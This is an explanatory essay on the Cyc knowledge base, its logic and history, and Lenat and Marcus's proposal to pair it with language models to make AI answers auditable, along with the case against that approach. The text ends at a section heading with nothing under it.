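# Joining Cyc-style logic to language models: would it make AI answers checkable?

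## What Cyc is and how it reasons

Cyc (pronounced "syke", from "encyclopedia") is a hand-built base of common-sense knowledge in formal logic, together with programs that reason over it. The computer scientist Doug Lenat began the project in 1984 and led it until his death in 2023. In his last months, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed joining Cyc, or something like it, to the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), they argued that Cyc can supply two things chatbots lack. One is a trace, the step-by-step record of the facts, rules and inferences behind a conclusion. The other is the provenance of each fact and rule, meaning where it came from and who entered it. They argued that these would make answers auditable, so that someone other than the builder could check the grounds of an answer and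 find an error in them.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could follow. A program picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the end, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Much of the output is true because the patterns of language reflect the world that people write about, but no step in the procedure looks a statement up or derives it from anything. Where the training text is sparse or wrong, the model still produces a likely-sounding continuation, just as fluently.

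Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine*, a real journal, and attributed it to people who had published there. This happened in early 2023. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which makes invented references easier to avoid and to catch, but they still generate their sentences by prediction.

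### Origins and size

Cyc began as a remedy for a weakness of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied a specialist's rules within one narrow field. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that such programs were brittle, failing on any problem their builders had not foreseen, and that adding knowledge to them took too much labour. When people run out of specialist knowledge, they fall back on general knowledge. Some of this is in encyclopedias, but Lenat set out to write down the part that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know it, for instance that an object can't be in two places at once.

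Cyc was first funded by the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that Motorola, Kodak, Hewlett-Packard and other American companies launched in 1982 because they feared Japanese competition. According to Stanford Magazine, Lenat moved to MCC in Austin, Texas, in 1984, and Cyc moved to a separate company, Cycorp, ten years later. Government and business contracts have funded it since. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described an application at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and receive candidates for a clinical study, with the reasoning behind each.

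*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of the facts the project's staff were entering, such as that nobody eats while asleep, that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks leave such things out, and saying them to an adult would be confusing or insulting.

To find these common-sense facts, Cycorp's ontologists (the staff who write the knowledge base) took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", everyone understands that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The ontologist concludes that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns lack heads, then tries to generalise each statement as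 far as possible while keeping it usually true. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Lenat planned to enter about a million assertions (single facts or rules) this way, after which the system would be able to learn much of the rest by reading. He expected to reach that stage in the mid-1990s, but it came far later, if at all.

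Published figures for Cyc's size differ. In 1995 Lenat reported roughly a million hand-written assertions about some 100,000 concepts, after 100 person-years of work, and added that the system had inferred and stored millions more. The usual figure for 2017 is 24.5 million assertions, and Cycorp's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* gives "some 25 million". Lenat and Marcus wrote of "tens of millions" in 2023 and put the labour at 2,000 person-years. Yuxi Liu's critical history, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), gives about 30 million. The figures may not all cover the same things, since Lenat counted hand-written and inferred assertions separately.

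The count is a poor measure of what Cyc contains, because one good rule can replace a vast number of facts. It would take on the order of a hundred million separate statements to say that no moose is a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Cyc's ontologists instead linked it to the Linnaean classification of species and added a single rule: if neither of two groups falls under the other, assume that they have no members in common.

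### CycL, the language of the knowledge base

Cycorp's staff write assertions in a formal language called CycL. A simple fact puts the relation first and the things it relates after it:

```
(#$capitalCity #$France #$Paris)
```

In English: the capital city of France is Paris. The marker `#$` shows that a word names a concept in Cyc's vocabulary. Rules use variables, which begin with a question mark:

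```
(#$implies
   (#$and (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUBSET)
          (#$genls ?SUBSET ?SUPERSET))
   (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUPERSET))
```

Here `#$isa` means "is a member of" and `#$genls` means "is a subcollection of". Under the rule, a member of a collection is also a member of any larger collection that contains it. From "Bill Clinton is a US president" and "US presidents are people", a program applying the rule derives that Bill Clinton is a person.

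CycL can also express a good deal that simpler formats can't. Many systems store knowledge as a knowledge graph, a web of links between pairs of things. A graph handles "Paris is the capital of France" easily but handles "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" awkwardly, and has no natural place for "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". Lenat and Marcus point to a further difficulty in the pair "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The English sentences have the same form, but logic has to separate them:

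- There is one king *x* such that, for every Swede *y*, *x* is *y*'s king: ∃*x* ∀*y* king(*x*, *y*).
- For every Swede *y* there is some mother *x*, who may differ from one Swede to the next: ∀*y* ∃*x* mother(*x*, *y*).

English readers use what they know about kings and mothers to pick the right meaning without noticing. Someone writing CycL must choose one order for the symbols, and the wrong order would mean that all Swedes have the same mother.

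### Defaults, contexts and rival arguments

Almost every rule in Cyc is default-true, meaning it holds unless an exception is known. Ontologists can attach exceptions to a whole type or to one individual, and exceptions can have their own exceptions. For example, teachers are mostly sedentary, but gym teachers are not, and a particular gym teacher may be sedentary while recovering from an injury.

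Early versions of Cyc attached a numeric certainty to every assertion. Lenat abandoned the practice because people had no basis for such precise numbers. For example, the chance that you can see someone's nose and not their heart is high, but nobody can justify calling it 0.99982. Builders of expert systems had been adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule narrowly override another, which became unmanageable with dozens of people making up figures for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc kept numbers only where real statistics existed. Elsewhere, an ontologist can state that one assertion is less likely than another.

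Cyc sorts assertions into named contexts, or microtheories, which resolves many apparent contradictions because each assertion only has to hold in its own context. One context assumes healthy, sighted adults in good light, who can see people's noses. In a context of total darkness, they can see nothing. Cyc can name several Jedi in the Star Wars context, but in the real-world context it answers that there are none. Each microtheory must be free of outright contradictions, though the knowledge base as a whole need not be. When a rule moves from one context to another, any assumptions the two contexts don't share must go with it. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. Contexts also save work, since nobody has to begin every assertion with "In the year 2023".

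Even after knowledge is sorted by context, rules that seem sound can support opposite answers. Cyc then collects all the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to rank them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of deciding which language Fred, a Spaniard living in Vitoria in the Basque Country, mainly speaks at home.

- Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, and Fred is a Spaniard. This supports Spanish.
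- Most residents of Vitoria, the example supposes, mainly speak Basque, and Fred lives there. This supports Basque.
- Comparatively few people anywhere speak Basque. This counts weakly against Basque.

Cyc ranks more specific arguments above more general ones, and a fact about Vitoria's residents is more specific than one about Spaniards or humanity. So its answer is Basque. In reality, Spanish is the main language of most people in Vitoria. Someone who knows the city could read the argument from Vitoria, see that its premise is false and remove it, and Cyc's answer would then be Spanish.

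### What Cyc states and how it computes

The more a logical language can express, the longer a general-purpose program takes to work out what follows from statements in it. Most builders of symbolic systems accept a less expressive language to get quick answers. Lenat's team kept an expressive language, CycL, and divided the system into two levels. The epistemological level holds every assertion in CycL. The heuristic level may hold the same knowledge again in several other forms, each suited to one of Cyc's heuristic-level modules, which are specialised reasoning programs that are each fast on one kind of problem. Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

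One module deals with relations that chain together, such as location. Using only the CycL assertions, a program would have to follow many links, from city to state to country and so on, to find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The module computes all such chains in advance and stores the results, so the answer takes one lookup. Other modules are much narrower. One solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc applies the most efficient module that can make some progress on a problem, then repeats the process on what remains until it reaches an answer or uses up its allotted time. Cyc also had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any CycL statement, which it used as a last resort until Cycorp switched it off around 2013.

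New modules have often come about because Cyc gave the right answers in a new field but took too long. In such cases, its engineers show the trace to human experts and ask how they avoid such laborious reasoning. The chemical module came about this way, from a notation that chemists use.

This arrangement makes Cyc's reasoning incomplete. Lenat wrote in 1995 that his team had given up any guarantee of finding everything that follows from the knowledge base, so an argument for a claim may exist even if Cyc returns none.

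### A worked example: the first step

Lenat and Marcus show the logic on a small scene. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling, and if so, why? Written in logic, and slightly shortened, the scene is:

```
∃p ∃d ∃e:  person(p) ∧ daughter(p, d) ∧ sees(p, e)
           ∧ action(e, Walking) ∧ performer(e, d)
           ∧ there is no earlier event in which d walks
```

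So there is a person *p*, a daughter *d* and an event *e*, in which *d* walks for the first time while *p* looks on. No statement in the scene concerns love, happiness or smiling. Those come from six common-sense rules, all default-true:

- **R1.** People love their children.
- **R2.** Learning that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
- **R3.** People smile when something makes them happy.
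- **R4.** For a person, taking a first step is a significant achievement.
- **R5.** Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what in it.
- **R6.** A person's daughter is one of that person's children.

In logic, R1 becomes ∀*x* ∀*y* ((person(*x*) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*)), which means that for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and *x* is a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*.

The method is proof by contradiction. The program adds the denial of what it is trying to show, "*p* is not smiling during *e*", and looks for a clash. At each step it takes two statements that share a term, matches them up and draws a new conclusion. R6 yields that *x* is a parent of *y*, and R1 requires exactly that, so the two combine into "people love their daughters". Lenat and Marcus print this step and the next and say that about half a dozen more complete the chain. Filled in from the rules,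 the trace runs:

| Step | Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People love their daughters | R6 and R1 |
| 2 | *p* loves *d* | Step 1 and the scene |
| 3 | *d* has achieved something significant | R4 and the scene |
| 4 | *p* knows that *d* is walking | R5 and the scene |
| 5 | The event makes *p* happy | R2 with steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | *p* is smiling | R3 and step 5 |
| 7 | Contradiction, so the denial is false | Step 6 and the denial |

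Step 5 joins several statements at once for brevity, but Cyc would combine them in pairs. Cyc uses templates to translate each CycL line into English, then applies further rules to join the lines into a paragraph that Lenat and Marcus call "somewhat stilted but readable". This paragraph is Cyc's answer to the question "Why?".

A step is still missing. R4 is about people, and the scene description includes the fact that *p* is a person but not that *d* is. Concluding that *d* is a person requires another rule, that a person's daughter is a person. Lenat and Marcus present their six rules as a selection from a larger set, so the omission isn't a mistake, but it does show how much a reader fills in without noticing.

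Lenat and Marcus call the reasoning wholly sound, meaning that if all the premises are true, including any that the table leaves out, the conclusion must be true. But it is an argument rather than a proof, because the rules hold only by default. For example, some parents do not love their children, and some people cry when they are happy. If Cyc also had the fact that *p* has a paralysed face and a rule that people with facial paralysis do not smile, it would have an argument that *p* does not smile, and that argument would be more specific than R3.

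Doubt also builds up along a chain of reasoning. If R1 to R5 each held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of one another, all five would hold in about 77 per cent. R6 is true by definition, so it adds no doubt. Lenat and Marcus call the smile "extremely likely", and they warn that logic can go wrong when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true. They also report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step rested on a separate rule that held 99 per cent of the time, again independently, all hundred would hold in about 37 per cent of cases.

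## Lenat and Marcus's case for joining Cyc to language models

Lenat and Marcus published their paper on 31 July 2023. Lenat died of bile duct cancer a month later, aged 72, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). Marcus wrote in a tribute that the two had spent the previous year on a much longer manuscript of nearly 40,000 words, part science and part oral history. Cyc is proprietary, and Marcus wanted Lenat to record what later researchers could learn from it, including why it had failed when it did and what he would have done differently. Progress slowed in 2023, when Marcus became busy with AI policy and Lenat fell ill. Lenat then wrote the shorter paper, drawing partly on the joint draft, and Marcus, who called himself a junior partner, helped polish it. In mid-July, in one of his last emails, Lenat pressed Marcus to get it out as soon as possible.

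The case for Cyc is mainly Lenat's. Marcus called Cyc an experiment "that never fully gelled", did not expect anyone to replace a language model with it, and thought the field would need a different way to reach the same goal.

Lenat's concern with explanation predated Cyc. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, he recalled that around 1980 doctors diagnosed his baby daughter with meningitis but could not clearly explain to her parents why they believed it or what the alternatives were. Ted Shortliffe, a colleague at Stanford, had built MYCIN, an expert system for blood infections, and they entered her case. MYCIN gave the same diagnosis and recommended the same therapy as the doctors, but it also listed the steps that led to each, so her parents could follow the reasoning.

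### The 16 requirements

Lenat and Marcus start from a list of 16 capabilities that a general AI should have for people to trust it where errors have serious consequences. Eleven of them concern how well the system reasons, what it can express, and how it handles interactions with people and the world.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Deduction | Countries have borders and Andorra is a country, so Andorra has borders |
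| Induction | One animal of a new species has eight legs and two wings, so most of the others probably do too |
| Abduction, or inference to the best explanation | A janitor sees chairs like last night's and presumes they are the same chairs |
| Analogy | Drawing on things that look unrelated to the matter at hand |
| Fluency with quantifiers | Telling "Every Swede has a king" from "Every Swede has a mother" |
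| Fluency with modal phrases | Reasoning about what one government hopes that another believes |
| Theory of mind | Being brief with a colleague and fuller with a stranger |
| Explicit ethics | Following principles that everyone affected can inspect |
| Sufficient speed | About a quarter of a second in conversation, but much longer for a 200-page grant proposal |
| Sufficient language and embodiment | Talking, seeing and handling objects as well as the task demands |
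| Broad and deep knowledge | Common sense, plus the ability to find and understand facts when needed |

The other five affect whether a person can check an answer. The first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get a more basic reason each time, until they reach first principles or facts that everyone accepts. Every fact and rule of thumb used should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus admit that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but say that scientists expect it and that it suits decisions about a family's health or money.

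Lenat and Marcus also want explanations to be concise and to leave out what the listener already knows. But an error may lie in one of the omitted steps, so an auditor would need the full trace.

A trustworthy system must also be able to retract its conclusions (defeasibility), because rules that are true by default have exceptions. Even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have had an exception somewhere, or there would already have been infinitely many people. When new information arrives, the system should revise its earlier answers as well as its beliefs, and in critical work it may need to tell people who received an answer that the answer no longer holds. It can do this efficiently only if it has kept a trace, a record of which facts each answer rested on.

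Many questions, such as which car to buy, have no single right answer. For these, Lenat and Marcus want ranked arguments for and against each option, like those Cyc gives about Fred's language. People tend to prefer recent arguments to stale ones, short arguments to long ones, and experts' arguments to novices'. They also prefer an argument that identifies the thing in question to one that only proves it exists. For example, at least two people in a building of 367 must share a birthday, but the argument that proves this doesn't identify them.

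The system should also keep track of context. Standing up and cheering is appropriate at a football game but not in a lecture, and who is king of Sweden depends on the year. Writers leave most of this unstated, so a model trained on their text may mix up claims that hold in different contexts.

The last of the five is knowledge of one's own limits, which Lenat and Marcus call meta-knowledge. A system should know what it does and doesn't know and how good it is at various tasks, and should not offer a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported conclusion. It should be able to explain why it has changed its mind since yesterday. Lenat and Marcus also want it to work out in advance what might change its mind again, then watch for signs that this is happening.

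Lenat and Marcus say that the language models of 2023 struggled with most of the list, and that Cyc has engineering solutions for all 16 items, some elegant and others the product of "a lot of elbow grease". They report no scores for either, and their evidence against language models is a set of examples. ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also erred when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Newer models may well get such questions right, but the argument for Cyc does not depend on these failures, because a model can also give a correct answer without grounds that anyone can check.

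### The argument in five premises

Lenat and Marcus do not set their argument out formally. It runs roughly like this:

1. Where errors are costly, an AI's answer should come with an explanation, including the provenance of everything the explanation relies on.
2. Language models cannot give such an explanation.
3. Programs that reason in explicit logic can.
4. Cyc shows that this is possible in a logic about as expressive as English, at a usable speed.
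5. Pairing Cyc with a language model would give the language model's answers the same property.

Lenat and Marcus mention an exception to the first premise. Calculators lack almost all of the 16 capabilities, yet people trust them because they understand when to use them and for what. Reliability on a well-understood task can therefore replace explanation. The premise is more persuasive where a track record is hard to build because cases differ a great deal or it takes years to find out whether an answer was right, as in much of medicine.

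The second premise was already Cycorp's position on machine learning in general. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) claims that machine learning "can never give an explicit step-by-step explanation" of a conclusion and that Cyc always can. A language model will write out reasons when asked, but it produces them the same way it produces the answer, by predicting likely text, so they are not guaranteed to match what led to the answer. The physician who received an invented journal article had asked for the kind of provenance that Lenat and Marcus have in mind.

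That is one case, and Lenat and Marcus do not measure how often a model's stated reasons are wrong. Their premise could also fail. If a model wrote out an argument and a reader could check every step and source, the reader could audit the answer without knowing what had happened inside the model. Much of the dispute over whether language models need to be joined to a system like Cyc depends on how often they can write such arguments.

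The third premise is the least contentious, because a program that derives its conclusions step by step can store what it combined at each step. That record shows a critic where to look for errors, but the statements in it can still be false, as the premise about Vitoria's residents was.

The fourth premise introduces most of what is distinctive about Cyc. Lenat and Marcus dismiss the restricted logics of other symbolic systems as "baby-talk". To show what a logic must handle in ordinary writing, they quote the opening sentence of a CNN story from March 2023, which reports a shift in Ron DeSantis's tone on the war in Ukraine, what he called Putin, what he thought should happen to Putin, and the interview in which he said so. Even standard first-order logic, used in the first-step example, is not expressive enough for this sentence.

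They say that Cyc's hundred-step arguments often take only seconds. On a typical laptop, it can work out almost at once how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, although nobody entered that fact. That speed depends entirely on the specialised modules. Before Cycorp switched off the general theorem prover, Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. So Cyc can only draw conclusions that some module can reach, even though CycL can express almost anything. The premise holds for the kinds of problem that Cycorp has built modules for, but it is hard to judge from outside how much of everyday reasoning those cover.

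Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose research group has used Cyc's representations for decades, gives the case some support. He told Marcus that Cyc "remains the most advanced in terms of expressiveness", even though industry now has knowledge bases with billions of facts. His comment is more about what Cyc can state than how fast it reasons, and the speed figures come from Lenat himself.

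The fifth premise is about a joined system, which did not exist when Lenat and Marcus wrote. They support the premise with five proposals and one finished project.

### Five ways to pair them

The first proposal is to use Cyc to catch false statements. A language model and Cyc would act as devil's advocates, each trying to explain the opposite of the other's claims. If a chatbot claimed that someone was in two cities at the same time, Cyc could argue from the rule that nobody can be in two places at once, and a person could read the argument.

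Lenat and Marcus also suggest a weaker test, which is to be suspicious of any claim by a language model that no logical argument supports. But Cyc's knowledge has gaps and its reasoning is incomplete, so it will find no argument for many true claims. They also suggest being suspicious when Cyc deduces something that hardly ever turns up in human writing. But they also say that people seldom write down what everyone knows, so this test could cast doubt on common-sense truths. They acknowledge that this kind of integration is hard, noting that Google's chatbot Bard still made things up even though it offered to check its answers with a search.

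The second proposal is to use Cyc as a source of training text. A web search for "Do people believe that cats can breathe?" returned tens of millions of results that answered related questions, but none that answered that one. Cyc could fill such gaps. In a single step of reasoning, it could generate tens of billions of new conclusions from its existing knowledge, and developers could train future models on millions or billions of them. Cyc might also screen existing training text, removing falsehoods or adding the context in which they are true. Lenat and Marcus note that this screening would require Cyc to understand English better than it did at the time.

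A model trained this way might make fewer mistakes, but it would still answer by predicting text, and its answers would not come with a trace. The second proposal therefore does little to support the fifth premise.

In the third proposal, the help runs the other way, from the language model to Cyc. The model would translate sentences into CycL as candidates for the knowledge base. Lenat and Marcus had seen GPT-3 produce a CycL sentence with serious mistakes, but they thought that it might be easier for Cyc to repair a garbled translation than to start from English alone. They describe three processes that could run in alternation:

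- The language model translates sentences from its training text into CycL. Cyc corrects each one, and checks whether it can already prove it or disprove it, or whether an existing assertion could be strengthened to cover it.
- Cyc turns assertions it already holds into English, and the language model translates them back. Since the original CycL is available, Cycorp can use it to correct the model.
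- Editors and engineers improve Cyc's English, perhaps borrowing the language model's varied phrasing, until the model can take over the job.

If this worked, it would ease the labour problem that has limited Cyc from the start. It would also change the provenance of rules, because the source of a rule would be a model's interpretation of some text instead of a named ontologist. Lenat and Marcus say that ontologists check every assertion by hand before it enters Cyc, and they want the new process to be as automatic as possible. The more automatic it is, the less an auditor can learn from a record of who entered a rule.

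The fourth proposal is to extend what a language model can infer. Cyc would take the most recent statements in a conversation and work out what follows from them, and either Cyc or the language model would put the results into English. Lenat and Marcus say this depends on the second and third proposals succeeding first. They compare the proposal to the extension that connected ChatGPT to WolframAlpha, a system that computes answers from curated data and formulas.

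The fifth proposal, using Cyc to explain answers, is the closest to the paper's main claim and the least worked out. Lenat and Marcus write that language models are unsuitable for work such as medical decision-making, because the models cannot show the trustworthy knowledge behind each step, and that Cyc "can provide exactly this". They give an example from genetics but do not describe how Cyc would find the grounds for a particular chatbot answer.

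### The gene-disease project

Cycorp carried out this project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine. Hospitals now routinely sequence patients' DNA, so large databases list each patient's point mutations (changes to a single letter of the DNA) and the disease that brought the patient in. Statistical programs can search these databases for mutations that tend to occur with a particular disease. But many of the correlations they find are noise, and Lenat said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that these correlations had led doctors into fruitless investigations.

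Cyc treated each correlation as a hypothesis and looked for a chain of causes, perhaps 10 to 30 steps long, that could lead from the mutation to the disease. In Lenat's example, a mutation alters a protein, which speeds up a reaction in part of the body. This raises the level of active vitamin D in the blood, which several steps later interferes with how the body breaks down and renews bone, and the patient develops osteoporosis early in life.

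Lenat said that nobody should trust such a chain any more than the original correlation, except for two things. If Cyc could find no chain, the correlation was probably noise. If it did find one, the chain usually led to intermediate predictions. In the example, the patients should have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the database. Finding no increase would count strongly against the chain, while finding one would count somewhat in its favour. According to Lenat, this let researchers concentrate on the very small share of correlations that had an explanation, especially those with a confirmed prediction. He and Marcus add that Cyc could explain a given correlation far more quickly than it could search unguided for plausible causal chains.

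The procedure is good because it tests the explanation as well as supplying it. But Lenat did not say how many correlations Cyc examined or how many later held up, and there appears to be no independent published account of the project.

It is also an imperfect model for explaining a chatbot's answers. Cyc was explaining statistical correlations, which reached it in a simple, fixed form that linked a mutation to a disease. A chatbot answers in open-ended English, which someone or something must translate into logic before Cyc can begin. Cyc's chain of reasoning also explained how the mutation might cause the disease, not how the statistical program had found the correlation. Similarly, Cyc could at best give independent grounds for believing a chatbot's answer, without revealing how the chatbot had reached it. Those grounds may be enough for auditing, because a person who can check them has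 a reason to accept or reject the answer. But they would not be a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the answer, and they would tell the person little about whether to trust the chatbot's next answer.

### What Lenat and Marcus concede

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge Cyc's weaknesses. They write that its knowledge is deep and broad, but "often not deep and broad enough". Its ability to understand and write English is also often not good enough, and certainly not as good as that of ChatGPT or Bard. Cyc can reason quickly, but it often responds more slowly than chatbots, which always respond at the speed of conversation.

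A checker with gaps in its knowledge cannot distinguish a false claim from one its knowledge doesn't cover. A checker with weak English depends on the language model to restate the claim in a form it can use, and the model may get the claim wrong. The concession about speed weakens the fourth premise, which requires Cyc to be fast enough for the particular task. This requirement is much easier to meet in a research project on genes than in a conversation.

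The concession about coverage is surprising because Lenat had told Fridman, before ChatGPT appeared, that his team had nearly finished entering common sense and was mostly adding specialist knowledge for particular customers. Both statements can be true, since a knowledge base may cover what people expect strangers to know and still lack most of what they ask chatbots about.

### Since 2023

No one, including Cycorp, appears to have published a working system that joins Cyc to a language model. On its current website, Cycorp describes hospital operations and supply chains as uses for Cyc and offers it as a foundation for a company's "Knowledge Layer". In its answers to common questions, Cycorp says that Cyc can "sanity check" machine learning output, which is close to the first proposal, but it does not mention language models.

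Other researchers have pursued the same aim without Cyc. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, reported on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, including Cyc veterans. They quoted Lenat's guess from 1995 that most applications would one day draw on a suite of sources, including neural networks, "one of which will be Cyc". They judged it still unsettled how far users could get without a store of everyday common sense. But they propose a new, open resource, because the restrictions on Cyc make it hard for a community to build on. Like Lenat and Marcus, they want each formal statement to come with its provenance. Some researchers have also tried to meet the list of 16 requirements with a smaller logic system called s(CASP) instead of Cyc.

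WolframAlpha's successor services are probably the closest thing now in use to the fourth proposal. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram announced several ways for language models to call his company's software, including one that works with most consumer chatbots. This suits questions with a definite, computable answer, such as the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. The software is not built for Cyc's task of reasoning from common sense.

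Marcus believes that events have proved him right about neurosymbolic AI, meaning any system that combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that the leading companies were moving towards such hybrids without admitting it. o3 and Grok 4, models from OpenAI and xAI, can run code while they work on a question, and Marcus counts running code as using symbolic AI.

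Marcus made the same argument in 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described the program's core as a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, inside a loop that runs in a fixed, predictable way. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around the language model, and called Claude Code's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

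If ordinary software counts as symbolic AI, then Marcus is right that the combination he called for has happened on a large scale. That doesn't settle whether it delivers what he and Lenat asked for in 2023. When a model writes and runs a program, a person can check the calculation by reading the program and its output. But the model still decides what to calculate and writes the sentences that report the result. The if-then rules in Claude Code control what the software does next, but they don't provide a store of sourced facts about the world from which the answer follows.

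In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus called the neurosymbolic approach "just a starting point". He praised a hybrid that used nearly 100 times less energy than its rival, but added that its makers had built it for one purpose. He said he would prefer a general system that could work out for itself which rules a new task requires.

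## The case that language models do not need a hand-built knowledge base

Many AI researchers think language models do not need Cyc or anything like it. They point out that Cyc has produced few results in forty years. Language models, meanwhile, have learned much of the common sense that Lenat wanted to enter by hand, and they now write out their reasoning and link to their sources.

### Forecasts and results

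Lenat often put dates on his forecasts. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, a critical obituary of the project on the site *Yuxi on the Wired*, Liu collected them from papers, talks and old news stories and compared them with what happened. Most of the forecasts concern what Lenat called priming the knowledge pump, which meant entering enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to learn the rest by reading and, later, by running its own experiments.

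| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, in about 150 person-years | Lenat turned from the articles to the common sense behind them, and the labour reached 2,000 person-years |
| 1989–91 | Cyc knows enough by 1995 to learn by reading, perhaps at 10 million facts | In 1995 Cyc held about a million hand-written assertions, and Lenat gave it another ten years |
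| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Cyc's known users were government agencies and a small number of companies |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002, 100 million by 2007, and all human knowledge by 2011 | Around 30 million assertions by 2022 |
| 2015 | The pump is 95 per cent primed | In 2023 staff were still checking every new assertion by hand |

Lenat drew such a steep curve in 2001 because he hoped online volunteers would take over his staff's work. Wikipedia started that year. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, and later put out a game in which players marked statements as true or false. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, and Liu found no figures for what the players had contributed. In 2016 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was essentially done. Lucid, the company set up to sell it, was working on a personal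 assistant that would be less prone than Siri to silly misunderstandings. No such assistant seems to have reached the public.

Liu puts Cyc's total cost at about $200 million. The number of assertions doubled roughly every six years, and at that rate Cyc would reach 100 million assertions in 2032, 25 years late. An assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. Liu suspects the cost fell because the later assertions were mostly for particular customers, and business rules that are already written down are easier to formalise than common sense. The fall might instead mean that Cyc had begun to help build its own knowledge base.

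Outsiders can't tell how good Cyc is, which is a more serious complaint than a missed deadline, since a late product can still be good. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and Marcus himself wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, and that they could not work out what share of it dealt with common sense. A year later, Davis wrote that a person who is asked what interesting thing Cyc has done "is largely at a loss for an answer". Liu reviewed the known commercial projects and saw only expert systems, data integration and database search, much like the services that IBM and Oracle sell. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Domingos has little use for knowledge-based methods of any kind, but Davis, who is sympathetic to them, reported that this opinion was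 common even among specialists in formal knowledge.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes trying for years to see Cyc. He wanted to connect it to WolframAlpha so that the pair could solve word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain. WolframAlpha could do the subtraction, but recognizing that the question calls for subtraction takes common sense. Lenat promised him access several times but never gave it, and eventually admitted he worried that Wolfram would think Cyc "bogus". Wolfram calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that showed how much more than logic is needed to represent the world. He is not a neutral judge, since his company sells the computational language he prefers to logic.

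Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building what people know about a problem into their programs. This helps in the short run and is satisfying, but then progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes them. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess programs designed around human understanding of the game lost to deep search on fast hardware, and speech recognition programs that used knowledge about words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods. Sutton thinks that search and learning keep improving as computing power grows, and that researchers should stop trying to write down the contents of minds because they are too complex.

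Sutton doesn't discuss Cyc, but his description fits it closely, including the 1,100 specialised modules that its engineers wrote because general inference was too slow.

Defenders of logic can accept most of this history. The missed forecasts are about when Cyc would start learning by itself, which it does not need to do if it is joined to a language model. According to Lenat, the remaining obstacle was understanding English, and he hoped a language model would do that part. In each of Sutton's examples, it is easy to see which program did better. Nobody needs to know why a chess program made a winning move, but a patient may well want to know why a program recommends surgery. In 2025, after the success of language models, Chaudhri and colleagues still thought that a general knowledge resource was worth building.

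There is also some evidence that Cyc's general knowledge can be reused in new projects. Lenat said in a 2019 presentation that the Cleveland Clinic project had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already in its knowledge base. However, the figure is Lenat's own, and it comes from one hospital project. The joined system would need Cyc to know enough to check whatever a chatbot claims, and there is almost no published evidence on whether it does.

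### Common sense from text

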